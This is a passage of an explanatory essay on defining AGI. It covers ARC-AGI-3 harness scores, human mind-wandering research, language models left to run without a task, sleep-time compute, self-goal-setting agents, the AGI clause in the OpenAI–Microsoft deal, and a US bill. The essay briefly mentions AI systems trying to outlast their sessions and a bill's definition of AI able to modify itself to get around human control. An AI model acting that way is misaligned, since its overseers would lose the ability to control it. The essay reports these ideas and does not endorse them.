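In the standard harness, the model can carry forward notes it writes in its reply, but it loses its hidden reasoning, the working it generates before the reply. Suppose a model playing cd82 reasons on its fourth move that turning the container changes where the paint lands. If it doesn't note this, it may have to work it out again on the fifth. The other setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, saves the reasoning and passes it back with the next request. When the record gets too long, the software condenses it, a step called compaction.

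With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when set to do no extra reasoning before its replies, while in the standard harness it reached only 62.7% at maximum effort. When both setups won the same game at the same effort, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens in total and were about 3.7 times as fast. One would expect this if the model no longer had to work things out repeatedly.

In the standard results, Astra oddly scored higher with no extra reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). ARC Prize does not explain this. One guess is that without hidden reasoning, the model did more of its working in the visible reply, which the harness kept.

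TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is in the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement. This reading fits ARC Prize's original position that an AGI should not need outside help that people can do without. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

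But the standard harness also makes the model forget its thoughts after each move and rely on a note, while the human players in the San Francisco test centre could remember theirs. Chollet accepts part of this argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He thinks it fair to use general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report the settings and the cost.

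The higher score is the better guide to whether AI systems can learn unfamiliar games. The adapter contains no information about the games, unlike the Duke harness, whose builders had studied some of them. Memory alone can't explain the result either. OpenAI gave Sol the same two aids (retained reasoning and compaction) and it reached 38.3%, so most of the gap between that and 99.9% must come from the model. The standard score measures something narrower, which is how well a model chooses what to write down. A bookkeeping system needs that skill when it hands over its own work from one day to the next.

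Training on similar games could also have raised the scores. The private games protect the benchmark against models that have memorised particular solutions, but developers had been able to study the format since July 2025 and could still generate thousands of games in the same style. ARC Prize suspects they did this with the earlier puzzles. Outsiders cannot tell how much developers trained this way. Wins that relied on such training would still be real, but they would be weaker evidence of skills unrelated to small coloured grids.

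### Inferring a goal and choosing one

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper calls goal-setting "a cornerstone of autonomy" and defines it as identifying interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions. The agent must decide what to aim for using cues in the game and its own "intrinsic drive". By September, ARC Prize was describing goal-setting more modestly, as identifying target states "with only sparse rewards". Sparse rewards are infrequent signals of success, which in this case come when the player completes a level.

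The September wording describes the test better. Of the five things a person may supply, ARC Prize supplies the trigger by starting the game, the task by choosing which game to play, and the goal by telling the system to win. It hides only what counts as winning. The system has to work that out, then determine its own steps and correct its own mistakes.

Finding out a goal is different from choosing one, because someone else has already fixed the right answer. The designer of cd82 decided that the player should copy the picture. A player who ignored the picture and painted something more beautiful would score zero, and so would the kind of AGI Deutsch has in mind if it was more interested in painting something of its own. ARC-AGI-3 gives the same score for choosing a different goal as for failing to understand the intended one, so an examiner could not tell the two apart from the score alone.

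ARC Prize's study of people had the same difficulty. Participants received $5 for each game they won, and a few rushed, abandoning hard games to try more of the easy ones. ARC Prize excluded their sessions from the analysis because these participants seemed to have misunderstood the payments. That was sensible for a study of learning. But they may have understood the payments and preferred to earn as much as possible in 90 minutes. If so, the analysis excluded the only participants known to have pursued a goal other than the designers'.

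A defender of the benchmark could reply that inferring goals is most of what people do when they set goals. A new employee works out what her manager wants, and a guest works out what counts as polite in an unfamiliar house. Even people's deepest aims have outside causes, so perhaps nobody chooses goals in a stronger sense than ARC-AGI-3 requires. The game also gives no reward until the player completes the first level, so the player has to decide which of many possible changes on the screen is worth trying to bring about. Nobody has listed those intermediate goals, and without good ones the player will probably never discover the final goal.

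This is a good reply, and it shows that the benchmark tests more than following instructions. Suppose an owner tells her bookkeeping system to "sort out whatever is wrong with these books". The system must infer what result she would accept, and a system that can do this needs much less direction than one that needs every requirement written down. In practice, this ability may matter more than self-direction, which most owners don't want.

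It doesn't remove the difference, though. Once the employee has worked out what her manager wants, she can still ask whether to do it. She might decide that the project is a waste of time and propose another, or look for a different job. Several answers could be reasonable, and her choice depends on what she cares about. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a system can decide if a goal is worth pursuing, so winning doesn't show whether it can.

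A test of choosing an aim would need a game with several worthwhile endings, or none, and no instruction to win. The examiner could then see whether a system settles on an aim, keeps to it when something easier appears, and changes it for a good reason. But there would be no baseline number of moves, because players could have different aims. The test would also measure a propensity more than a capability.

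### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

OpenAI used the 99.9% in its claim that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize calls the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It points out that the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most of the real world.

The low scores in March were stronger evidence against AGI than the high scores in September are in favour of it, because the definition covers any skill that a person can acquire. One simple skill that people can learn and a system can't is enough to show that the system falls short, while success in 55 small games leaves almost all other skills untested. Treating the two results differently might look like moving the goalposts, since ARC Prize had presented its data on human players in April as proof that AGI did not yet exist, and five months later a model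 beat the human baseline on nearly every level. But under this definition no single benchmark can ever establish that AGI has arrived, and ARC Prize accepts this when it describes its series as measuring a gap that moves as AI improves.

The ARC Prize Foundation is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Faisal reports that it hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not just the use of known ones. Scoring these tasks will be harder than counting moves. If the designers set a problem and know what a solution looks like, the system is again working toward a goal they built in, though reaching it may take real inventiveness. If they leave the problem open, somebody will have to judge whether the system chose something worth inventing.

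## 2001 to 2026: people and AI systems with no task to do

ARC-AGI-3 hides the goal but still gives the system a game to play. Researchers have also studied people, and more recently AI systems, with no task at all. A responsive system stops once it has answered, whereas people keep thinking. Much of the evidence suggests that something other than pursuing their own goals keeps people thinking.

### The resting brain

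Brain researchers came to the subject indirectly. To find out which regions a task uses, they scan people during the task and during a control condition, such as lying quietly, and compare the two. They kept finding that mostly the same regions were less active during tasks than at rest, whatever the task. One explanation was that people at rest were doing something else that used these regions, which would make rest just another task.

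Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, tested this by measuring the share of oxygen each region takes from the blood. When a region becomes more active, its blood supply rises more than its oxygen use, so the share falls. Suppose a region receives 100 units of oxygen and uses 40. If it becomes more active, it might receive 130 and use 42, and its share drops from 40% to 32%. A region that was unusually active at rest should therefore take a smaller share than the rest of the brain.

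Raichle and colleagues scanned two groups of 19 adults who lay awake with their eyes closed. None of the 13 regions they examined differed significantly from the brain's average. In a third group of 11, blood flow in these regions did not change significantly when people opened their eyes and looked at a cross on a screen. The researchers concluded that the regions have a steady level of activity that demanding tasks interrupt, and they called this the brain's default mode.

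The study measured oxygen and blood flow and did not examine what anyone was thinking. Raichle and colleagues suggested that the default mode involves gathering and evaluating information about the surroundings and the body, which would help an animal notice predators. They also pointed out that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses nearly 20% of its oxygen, though this figure does not show how much of that oxygen is used for thinking.

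In *Functional connectivity in the resting brain* (2002), Greicius, Krasnow and colleagues investigated whether the regions work together as a network. In *What we talk about when we talk about the default mode network* (2014), Callard and Margulies credit them with the name "default mode network" but warn against tying the network too closely to mind-wandering. The network is also active when people deliberately recall the past, imagine their future or work out what somebody else is thinking, according to *Mind-wandering as spontaneous thought* (Christoff, Irving and colleagues, 2016). A scan showing activity there is therefore poor evidence that a person's thoughts are idle.

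### How often minds wander

Killingsworth and Gilbert (2010), in *A Wandering Mind Is an Unhappy Mind*, used an iPhone app to ask people at random moments of the day how they felt on a scale from 0 to 100, what they were doing, and whether they were thinking about something else. Among 2,250 adults, minds were wandering in 46.9% of samples, and in at least 30% of samples during every activity except making love.

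The figure of 46.9% is probably too high as a general estimate. Kawashima, Hinuma and Tanaka (2023), in *Ecological momentary assessment of mind-wandering*, combined 16 sets of results and found an average of 34.5%. Rates were about 11 points higher in studies that used people's own phones, as Killingsworth and Gilbert's did. "About a third" is a safer summary than "almost half", although rates varied too much between studies for any single figure to be reliable.

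People were also less happy when their minds wandered, by 8.8 points on average, but this depended heavily on where their thoughts went.

| Topic | Share of wandering thoughts | Difference in happiness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | 42.5% | −0.5 (not significant) |
| Neutral | 31% | −7.2 |
| Unpleasant | 26.5% | −23.9 |

If each difference is weighted by how common its topic was, unpleasant thoughts account for nearly three-quarters of the total. The study's title is therefore mostly true of minds that wander to unpleasant things.

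These studies count any thought about something other than the current activity as mind-wandering. A bookkeeper who plans dinner while reconciling a bank statement is mind-wandering, even though she has a task. The studies show that people often think about something other than their task, but they do not isolate what people do when they have no task.

### Fifteen minutes alone

*Just think* (Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues, 2014) came closer to that situation. In most of its 11 studies, people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone with nothing to do but think. In one study, participants first felt an electric shock and said whether they would pay to avoid another. They then spent 15 minutes alone with a button that delivered the shock. Among the 42 who had said they would pay to avoid it, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once.

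Wilson and colleagues concluded that many people would rather shock themselves than be alone with their thoughts, although fewer than half of their participants overall (18 of 42, or 43%) pressed the button. Fox, Thompson and colleagues reexamined the original data in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014) and found that only 17% gave themselves more than two shocks. When the experimenters asked the 18 why, 14 mentioned curiosity or interest in the shock, and four mentioned boredom. Across the earlier studies, people rated their enjoyment of the thinking period at an average of 5.2 out of 9, where 5 meant "somewhat enjoyable".

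Wilson, Gilbert and colleagues replied in *Would you fund this movie?* (2014) that they had expected people to enjoy thinking and were surprised when participants did not enjoy it very much. That makes it less likely that they were looking for this result, but does not explain why people pressed the button.

Eder, Maas and colleagues (2022) addressed that question directly in *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*. They reasoned that people who only wanted a distraction from thinking would choose the mildest shock, so they offered a choice of shocks. In the first experiment, 62 of 70 people gave themselves at least one. Most tried every kind, including the strong one. Helping people to think pleasant thoughts didn't stop them. Eder and colleagues concluded that many participants were curious about the shocks, which fits what Wilson's participants had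 said.

Both teams also told their participants what to do. Eder and colleagues' instructions included "entertain yourself with your thoughts" and "You can think about anything you want". People in these studies therefore had a task, though a very open one, and some found it difficult. *Psychological and physiological effects of applying self-control to the mobile phone* describes four studies by Alahmadi and colleagues in which people told to think about whatever they wanted enjoyed it less, and had more mind-wandering, than people who had pleasant topics to think about.

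### Whether idle thought helps creative work

If idle thinking produces ideas that deliberate thinking misses, a system that stops between requests might be less creative. *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation* describes the best-known evidence, a 2012 experiment by Benjamin Baird and colleagues. Participants listed unusual uses for everyday objects, then tried the same objects again. Three groups took a break in between, during which one did a demanding memory task, another did an easy one, and the third sat quietly. A fourth group had no break. Only the group that did the easy task improved.

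That group also reported the most thoughts unrelated to what they were doing, so Baird and colleagues inferred that mind-wandering had helped. But the people who sat quietly with nothing else to do did not improve, as they should have if idleness itself produced ideas. An earlier meta-analysis by Sio and Ormerod, cited in *Propensity or diversity?*, also found that easy tasks generally helped more than rest.

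Later studies have often failed to confirm the role of mind-wandering. Baird and colleagues had asked people about their thoughts afterwards, when memory can be unreliable. Smeekens and Kane instead interrupted people during the break to ask what they were thinking. In three studies, those who reported more wandering thoughts did no better when they returned to the problem. *Balancing spontaneous and controlled thought* calls the overall evidence mixed. A break can help with a hard problem, but nobody has established that mind-wandering is the reason.

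### Spontaneous but not chosen

Christoff and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too much on subject matter to define mind-wandering. Suppose a bookkeeper on a bus thinks about a supplier's complaint. Her thoughts may drift from the complaint to the supplier's accent to a holiday in Spain, or they may keep returning to the complaint for half an hour. Both patterns are unrelated to riding a bus, but only the drifting is mind-wandering, while the repeated return to the complaint is rumination.

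Their account distinguishes two kinds of constraint on how thoughts follow each other. People impose deliberate constraints on purpose, as when someone pulls her attention back to a dull lecture. Automatic constraints work without such control, as when a worry or a buzzing fly holds her attention against her will. Thought is spontaneous when both are fairly weak. Deliberate constraints are weakest in dreams, stronger in mind-wandering, stronger still in creative thinking, and strongest in goal-directed thought. In rumination, the automatic constraints are strong.

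On this account, a thought is spontaneous partly because deliberate control over it is weak, so it can arise without anyone choosing it. Spontaneous thoughts often concern a person's goals, such as finishing an essay due on Friday, but thinking about a goal is different from choosing one.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger draws a stronger conclusion in *The myth of cognitive agency* (2013), which describes mind-wandering as a loss of mental autonomy. His test is whether a person can stop a train of thought. *M-Autonomy*, a commentary on his work, calls this ability "veto control". Someone who has been daydreaming for five minutes without noticing could not have decided to stop, because she did not know she was doing it. Metzinger concludes that most conscious thought happens in people rather than being something they do, and that they lack mental autonomy for about two-thirds of their conscious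 lives.

Metzinger's estimate looks high. If a person is awake for 16 hours a day and her mind wanders 34.5% of that time, it wanders for about five and a half hours. Even if she dreamed through all eight hours of sleep, the total would be 56% of the day. Killingsworth and Gilbert's rate would raise it to 65%. The estimate can therefore be right only if people's minds wander often and they dream a great deal, or if they have other kinds of lapse. People also sometimes let their minds wander on purpose, according to *Cognitive state monitoring for neuroadaptive information visualization*, and someone who has decided to daydream may still be able to stop.

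Still, his main point doesn't depend on the exact fraction. If people had no control over a third of their waking thoughts, that would still show that thinking without a task is different from choosing one's goals. A responsive system differs from people in both ways, and a machine could do either without the other.

| | Works toward goals that others set | Chooses its own goals |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks only when called | A model that reports what the firm spent on freight | A program that decides what to pursue each time somebody starts it |
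| Goes on thinking when nobody asks | A clerk who keeps remembering unpaid bills on the bus | An accountant who decides on a walk to quit and write novels |

### Language models told to do what they want

Szeider (2025) aimed for the bottom right corner of that table, with agents that would keep running and choose for themselves what to do. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* put six language models into an agent loop without assigning them any work. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." When a model finished its reply, the program started it again with its earlier messages and a note it had written for itself. The model could save and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally wrote only when a model had written first. It could not use the web or run code.

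Each model had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in total. Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns: the model set itself a project and worked on it, ran experiments on its own behaviour, or wrote philosophy about its own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
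| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In one of the runs with OpenAI's o3, the model began by reviewing what it knew about how ants find food by following scent trails, a method programmers have imitated to find short routes through networks. In the third cycle it began work on a variation in which bad routes get a repellent scent. It worked out the mathematics for a toy case, planned an experiment and wrote a program for it. Since it could not run the program, it traced the steps in text and found four bugs.

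In one run, Gemini predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. Instead, it began by reading its stored description of itself. It recorded the failed prediction and revised the experiment to predict only the general type of action. In another run, Opus started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after someone replaces every plank, and applied it to its own identity.

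Three of the six models each stuck to one pattern in all three runs. If all three patterns were equally likely on every run, a given model would do this with a probability of 1/9, and at least three of the six would do it only about 2% of the time. So the differences between models are probably real, at least with this prompt. But Szeider derived the patterns from the same 18 runs, which makes consistent results more likely. He also set most of the models to choose their words with little or no randomness, which tends to make repeated runs alike, though Grok had the lowest randomness setting and showed all three patterns.

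The operator had some influence too. He told Gemini that its function was unguided exploration, and it adopted this as its purpose. When Opus asked about their exchange in terms of game theory, he replied that it could not be an infinite game because he was mortal. Opus then wrote about how limits create meaning. Sonnet sent an average of 8.3 messages per run and o3 sent 0.7, so some models had much more outside input than others.

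Szeider attributes the patterns to training on human writing and does not take them as evidence of self-awareness. He also had every model rate all 18 histories for signs of conscious experience, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same history could score anywhere from 1 to 9 depending on which model rated it, so the ratings are better evidence about the rater than about the history.

### Two copies of Claude

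Anthropic had reported a similar tendency in its system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them only an open-ended prompt, such as telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness or their own existence. After 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with emoji, Sanskrit or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift toward from different starting points. It said it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

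This setup can greatly amplify a slight tendency, because each copy's reply becomes the other's prompt. If every message were 10% more mystical than the last, the conversation would be 17 times as mystical after 30 turns. A human participant would probably have interrupted the drift by changing the subject. The result is good evidence of a propensity, but this kind of drift resembles mind-wandering or rumination more than a decision about what to pursue.

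Both experiments used models from 2025. Developers have since replaced them with models that they trained differently, so the particular habits may have changed.

### Whether an open prompt leaves the choice to the model

"Do what you want" is still an instruction, and Szeider's program triggered every cycle. He also described the agent in the prompt as designed for "continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore, so o3 was roughly following instructions when it compiled notes on ants. Szeider used the same system prompt throughout, so his results can't show how much the wording mattered. If a prompt that mentioned rest instead of exploration had stopped the projects, that would suggest that the original prompt had supplied the goal.

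But Wilson and Eder gave their participants a very similar instruction, and the experimenters did not choose the participants' daydreams about beach holidays. An open prompt can leave a real choice to whoever receives it. The stronger form of the objection is that, without the instruction, the people would still have thought about something, while the models would not have run at all.

People also departed from their instructions. In one of Wilson and colleagues' studies, participants did the thinking period at home, and 32% admitted cheating, for example by checking their phones or getting out of the chair. None of Szeider's agents asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after the session ended. This may be because the agents, unlike these participants, had no competing preference, or because their few tools gave them little opportunity to show one.

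Training may also explain the projects. Szeider suggests that GPT-5 and o3 have a strong bias toward completing tasks, which would not be surprising in models that developers trained to be useful. If so, a model's decision to start a project would mostly reflect that training, and an examiner would learn more about its self-direction by giving it a good reason to stop.

Szeider's experiment shows that a model can come up with a task and work on it for ten cycles when a prompt invites it to. It is weaker evidence of self-direction. The model had no assigned work, so the experiment cannot show whether a model would set such work aside for something it ranked higher.

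### Computing between requests

Other researchers have tried to give machines something like idle cognition, whether or not they choose goals. Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, proposes a loop that would run in the background:

1. A program picks two items at random from the system's memory.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second prompt has a model score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
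4. If the scores are high enough, the program stores the idea, which can then become half of a later pair.

Suppose a bookkeeping system has stored two notes. One records that the freight company changed its invoice numbers in March, and the other that two equal payments went to that company four days apart. Neither note is remarkable alone, but together they suggest that the firm paid the same invoice twice, once under each number. The loop can find this without anyone asking about duplicates.

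Most pairs lead nowhere. A memory of n items contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 items. If one pair in 10,000 is worth keeping, about 50 are good. A critic that wrongly approves 1% of the bad pairs would let through nearly 5,000 useless ones, and storing these would contaminate later searches. Gwern acknowledges that the loop may find ideas that merely fool the critic. He also guesses that the search could make a system up to about 20 times as expensive to run, and calls this extra cost the "daydreaming tax". *Daydream // Residue* (2026), a blog about one working version, reports that most runs produce nothing.

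Gwern's argument began with the puzzle of why language models knew so much but had made no major discoveries. That premise is out of date, because AI systems have since helped settle mathematical problems that people posed decades earlier. They can evidently make important discoveries on questions people give them, so the argument now applies only to discoveries that nobody knows to ask for. Even there, the evidence that mind-wandering helps human creativity is weak and gives little reason to expect that copying it will help machines, though the loop could still be useful even if mind-wandering does not help people.

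A more practical design prepares for questions that users are likely to ask. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the observation that a system often has the relevant documents long before it has a question about them. Normally the model receives the question q and the context c together and does all its reasoning while the user waits:

T_B(q, c) → a

Here a is the answer, and T_B stands for reasoning with a budget of B tokens. With sleep-time compute, the model first works on the context alone and writes an improved version, c′. When the question comes, it needs only a smaller budget, b:

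S(c) → c′, and later T_b(q, c′) → a

For the bookkeeping system, c is the March ledger. Overnight, the model might add up spending by supplier and list unusual payments. In the morning, it can answer the question about freight almost at once.

Lin and colleagues tested this by splitting mathematics problems into background and question. The models needed only about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on one set of problems and 18% on a harder set. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. But when models could use a lot of computation to answer questions in the simpler set, the ordinary method did slightly better, perhaps because the prepared notes contained distractions.

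Preparation also uses computation, so it saves money only if it is cheap or several questions share it. Lin and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does during preparation. Suppose preparation takes 10,000 tokens and cuts each answer from 1,000 tokens to 200. If a preparation token costs one unit, a single question costs 10,000 units without preparation and 12,000 with it, while ten questions cost 100,000 without it and 30,000 with it. In Lin and colleagues' test with ten questions per context, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5.

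The models in these tests are old, but the method doesn't depend on a particular model. It lets a system compute between requests without giving it goals of its own. The developer schedules the work and tells the model to draw useful inferences, and the user benefits from the result. Gwern's loop is similar, because its prompts specify what to look for and what counts as a good idea. Both systems follow standing instructions, like an agent that runs through a checklist on a timer, but their instructions leave more room to find something unexpected.

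### Agents that invent their own goals

Some researchers train agents to set their own goals so that the agents can learn without a teacher. They call such agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal". Cédric Colas and colleagues reviewed this work in 2022. Typically, the agent picks a goal, tries to reach it, records whether it succeeded, and picks another. It needs to avoid goals that are too easy or impossible, and one way is to prefer the goals on which it is improving fastest.

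Suppose a robot arm is practising three skills. Its success rate has risen from 95% to 96% at touching a block and from 30% to 50% at stacking two blocks, but has stayed at zero at throwing a block into a distant box. If the arm chooses goals in proportion to its recent progress, it will spend 20 of every 21 attempts on stacking. When it has mastered stacking, its progress there will slow and it will turn to something else, so nobody has to schedule its practice.

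Language models made it possible to describe goals in words. Voyager, a 2023 system that played the video game Minecraft, used GPT-4 to propose its next task based on what it had and could already do. But its designers used the prompt to give it the goal of discovering as many different things as possible, so Voyager showed initiative rather than self-direction.

In 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning in a method called Absolute Zero. The same model invents programming puzzles and tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, the model's reward for inventing a puzzle is:

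reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

The model gets no reward for inventing a puzzle that it always or never solves, and a reward of 0.875 for one that it solves in one attempt out of eight. It therefore learns to invent puzzles that are hard for it but not impossible. It improved at programming and mathematics without any practice problems written by people.

These agents do more for themselves than the ones Szeider studied, because they learn from the goals they set, but each agent's designers still fixed the standard for a good goal. Evolution arguably did the same for people by making them curious, and a child who builds towers all afternoon has still chosen to build them. But the child also cares about things other than getting better at towers, and may stop because her brother is crying. Absolute Zero's model has nothing comparable to weigh against its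 reward for puzzles, so it cannot decide that inventing puzzles is a poor use of its time.

The goal-setting in Absolute Zero also happens only during training. Unless a developer then puts the model in another loop, it only responds to requests and invents a new puzzle only when someone asks for one.

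## 2018 to 2026: OpenAI's definition and the claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI's April 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition has had unusual practical significance because the company's most important contract depended on it for several years.

The charter also promises that if another safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. Its example of "close" is a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Whether the promise applies depends on the definition of AGI. Legg's forecast of even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 is near that threshold, but he defines AGI by cognitive tasks, so it is unclear whether his forecast would count.

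### What "highly autonomous" adds

The charter does not explain "highly autonomous." The most natural reading is that the system can complete whole jobs without step-by-step instruction. The phrase is unlikely to mean choosing one's own goals, since work is economically valuable only if somebody will pay for it, and few owners would pay for unrelated work that a bookkeeping system chose to do. The definition also does not mention initiative, though many jobs require some.

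The phrase "outperform humans" does not already cover autonomy. A worker who needs constant direction is not very good at the job, but a system that needs it can still be better value than a person. Suppose a bookkeeper spends 20 hours on the month-end close at $40 an hour, and the owner spends one hour supervising, which costs her $100. The close costs $900. An AI system does it equally well for $50, but the owner spends six hours answering questions and approving entries. The close then costs $650, which is $250 less than with the bookkeeper, even though the system needs six times as much supervision.

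Omitting "highly autonomous" can therefore change whether a system counts as AGI, and people often omit or alter the phrase. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, quotes the definition in full but leaves the phrase out of his closing summary. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) drops only "highly", which matters less because OpenAI never specified how much autonomy counts as high. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, writes "automated" instead of "autonomous" and "all" work instead of "most". The second change makes AGI much harder to reach, since a single job that people still did better would rule it out. OpenAI has also used a definition that doesn't mention autonomy. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which could include a system that only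 answers questions.

The word "most" is also ambiguous, because work can be measured by the number of jobs or by pay. Suppose an economy has 55 office workers who earn $80,000 each and 45 manual workers who earn $40,000 each. An AI system that outperforms only 44 of the office workers outperforms people at 44% of jobs, but those jobs account for 57% of total pay. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that "economically valuable" involves a value judgement, because it depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. She also asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

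### Five stages, from chatbots to organisations

In July 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a scale for tracking its progress. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* first reported it, and Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) repeats the wording of a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced. The last column below describes the levels using the qualities distinguished earlier.

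| Level | OpenAI's description | What it mainly adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Task competence |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | More task competence |
| 3: Agents | Systems that can take actions | Autonomy |
| 4: Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Competence at finding something new |
| 5: Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Autonomy on a larger scale, and probably initiative |

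According to Bloomberg, a Level 2 system would solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate but no tools, and a Level 3 agent could spend several days acting on a user's behalf. OpenAI's leaders placed the company at Level 1 and close to Level 2.

Goldman (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* that AGI appears nowhere on the scale. Under the charter, a sufficiently broad Level 3 agent might qualify as AGI, since a system can outperform individual workers without being able to replace a whole company. Axios observed that none of the levels refers to AI acting on its own initiative without human direction. The wording does omit this, but an organisation could hardly function if someone outside it had to assign every task. Its purpose could still come from outside, as a founder gives a company its mission.

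Putting action after reasoning makes sense, because small errors ruin long jobs. But AI systems have not reached Levels 3 and 4 in order. By 2026 they were doing Level 4 work in mathematics but were not yet dependable Level 3 agents at bookkeeping.

### What AGI triggered in the Microsoft contract

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Goldman reports that OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI. The board could therefore end part of the deal by judging that OpenAI had met a vague term.

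The companies later agreed on a definition that was easier to measure. In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, and Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* both summarise the report.

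Profit is a poor measure of either autonomy or general competence. A chatbot with a billion users could meet this standard by earning $100 of profit from each, even if it acted only when prompted. A far more capable system might fail it because competition from equally good products kept prices low.

In October 2025 the companies agreed to take the final decision away from OpenAI's board. The table compares the terms of that deal (OpenAI, 2025) with the amended terms announced in April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

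| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI declares it and independent experts verify it | No role for the decision |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Exclusive until AGI, and lasting through 2032 even for later models | Non-exclusive through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments from its revenue | Until the experts verify AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
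| Sale of OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI | On any cloud |

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was 20% in 2024, according to Slashdot's summary, so OpenAI had a reason to want AGI declared early and Microsoft had a reason to want it declared late. An independent panel reduced that conflict, but the announcement did not specify what the experts would test.

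The April amendment made the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent advisory firm, both took this to mean the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI's president could therefore talk about AGI five months later without setting off a dispute over billions of dollars.

### How a US bill defines advanced AI

Lawmakers need a definition that lets companies know in advance whether a rule applies to them. In September 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would create a federal testing programme for advanced AI. Congress had not enacted it by February 2026, according to its entry in AGORA (2025), a database of AI legislation.

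The bill defines an advanced AI system only as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, regardless of its autonomy. Developers of such systems would have to join the programme and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Any company that released a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

A computing threshold is easy to check. If 100,000 chips each do 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁶ operations in just under 12 days. But the threshold is a crude guide to what a system can do, because a developer with a more efficient training method could build a more capable agent and stay below it.

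Long autonomous operation does appear in the bill, in a separate definition of artificial superintelligence, which requires three characteristics:

1. It can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time" in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
2. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

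The second condition resembles many definitions of AGI, so the bill reserves "superintelligence" for what other writers might call AGI with autonomy and the capacity to escape control. A system also counts if somebody could "easily" modify it to have all three characteristics. A model that only answers questions might therefore meet the first condition, because a developer can put it in an agent loop.

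The testing programme would help Congress judge how close AI was to superintelligence. Although the bill describes the danger in terms of autonomy, developers' duties, including reporting, would depend on the computing-power threshold.

It defines superintelligence as a kind of AI, and AI as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". On a literal reading, a system that had replaced all of those objectives with its own might not count as AI, or therefore as superintelligence. The drafters clearly did not intend this, because they list pursuing unintended goals as a form of losing control. A court could avoid the problem by looking at the objectives people originally gave the system.

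### What Altman, Brockman and Huang counted as AGI

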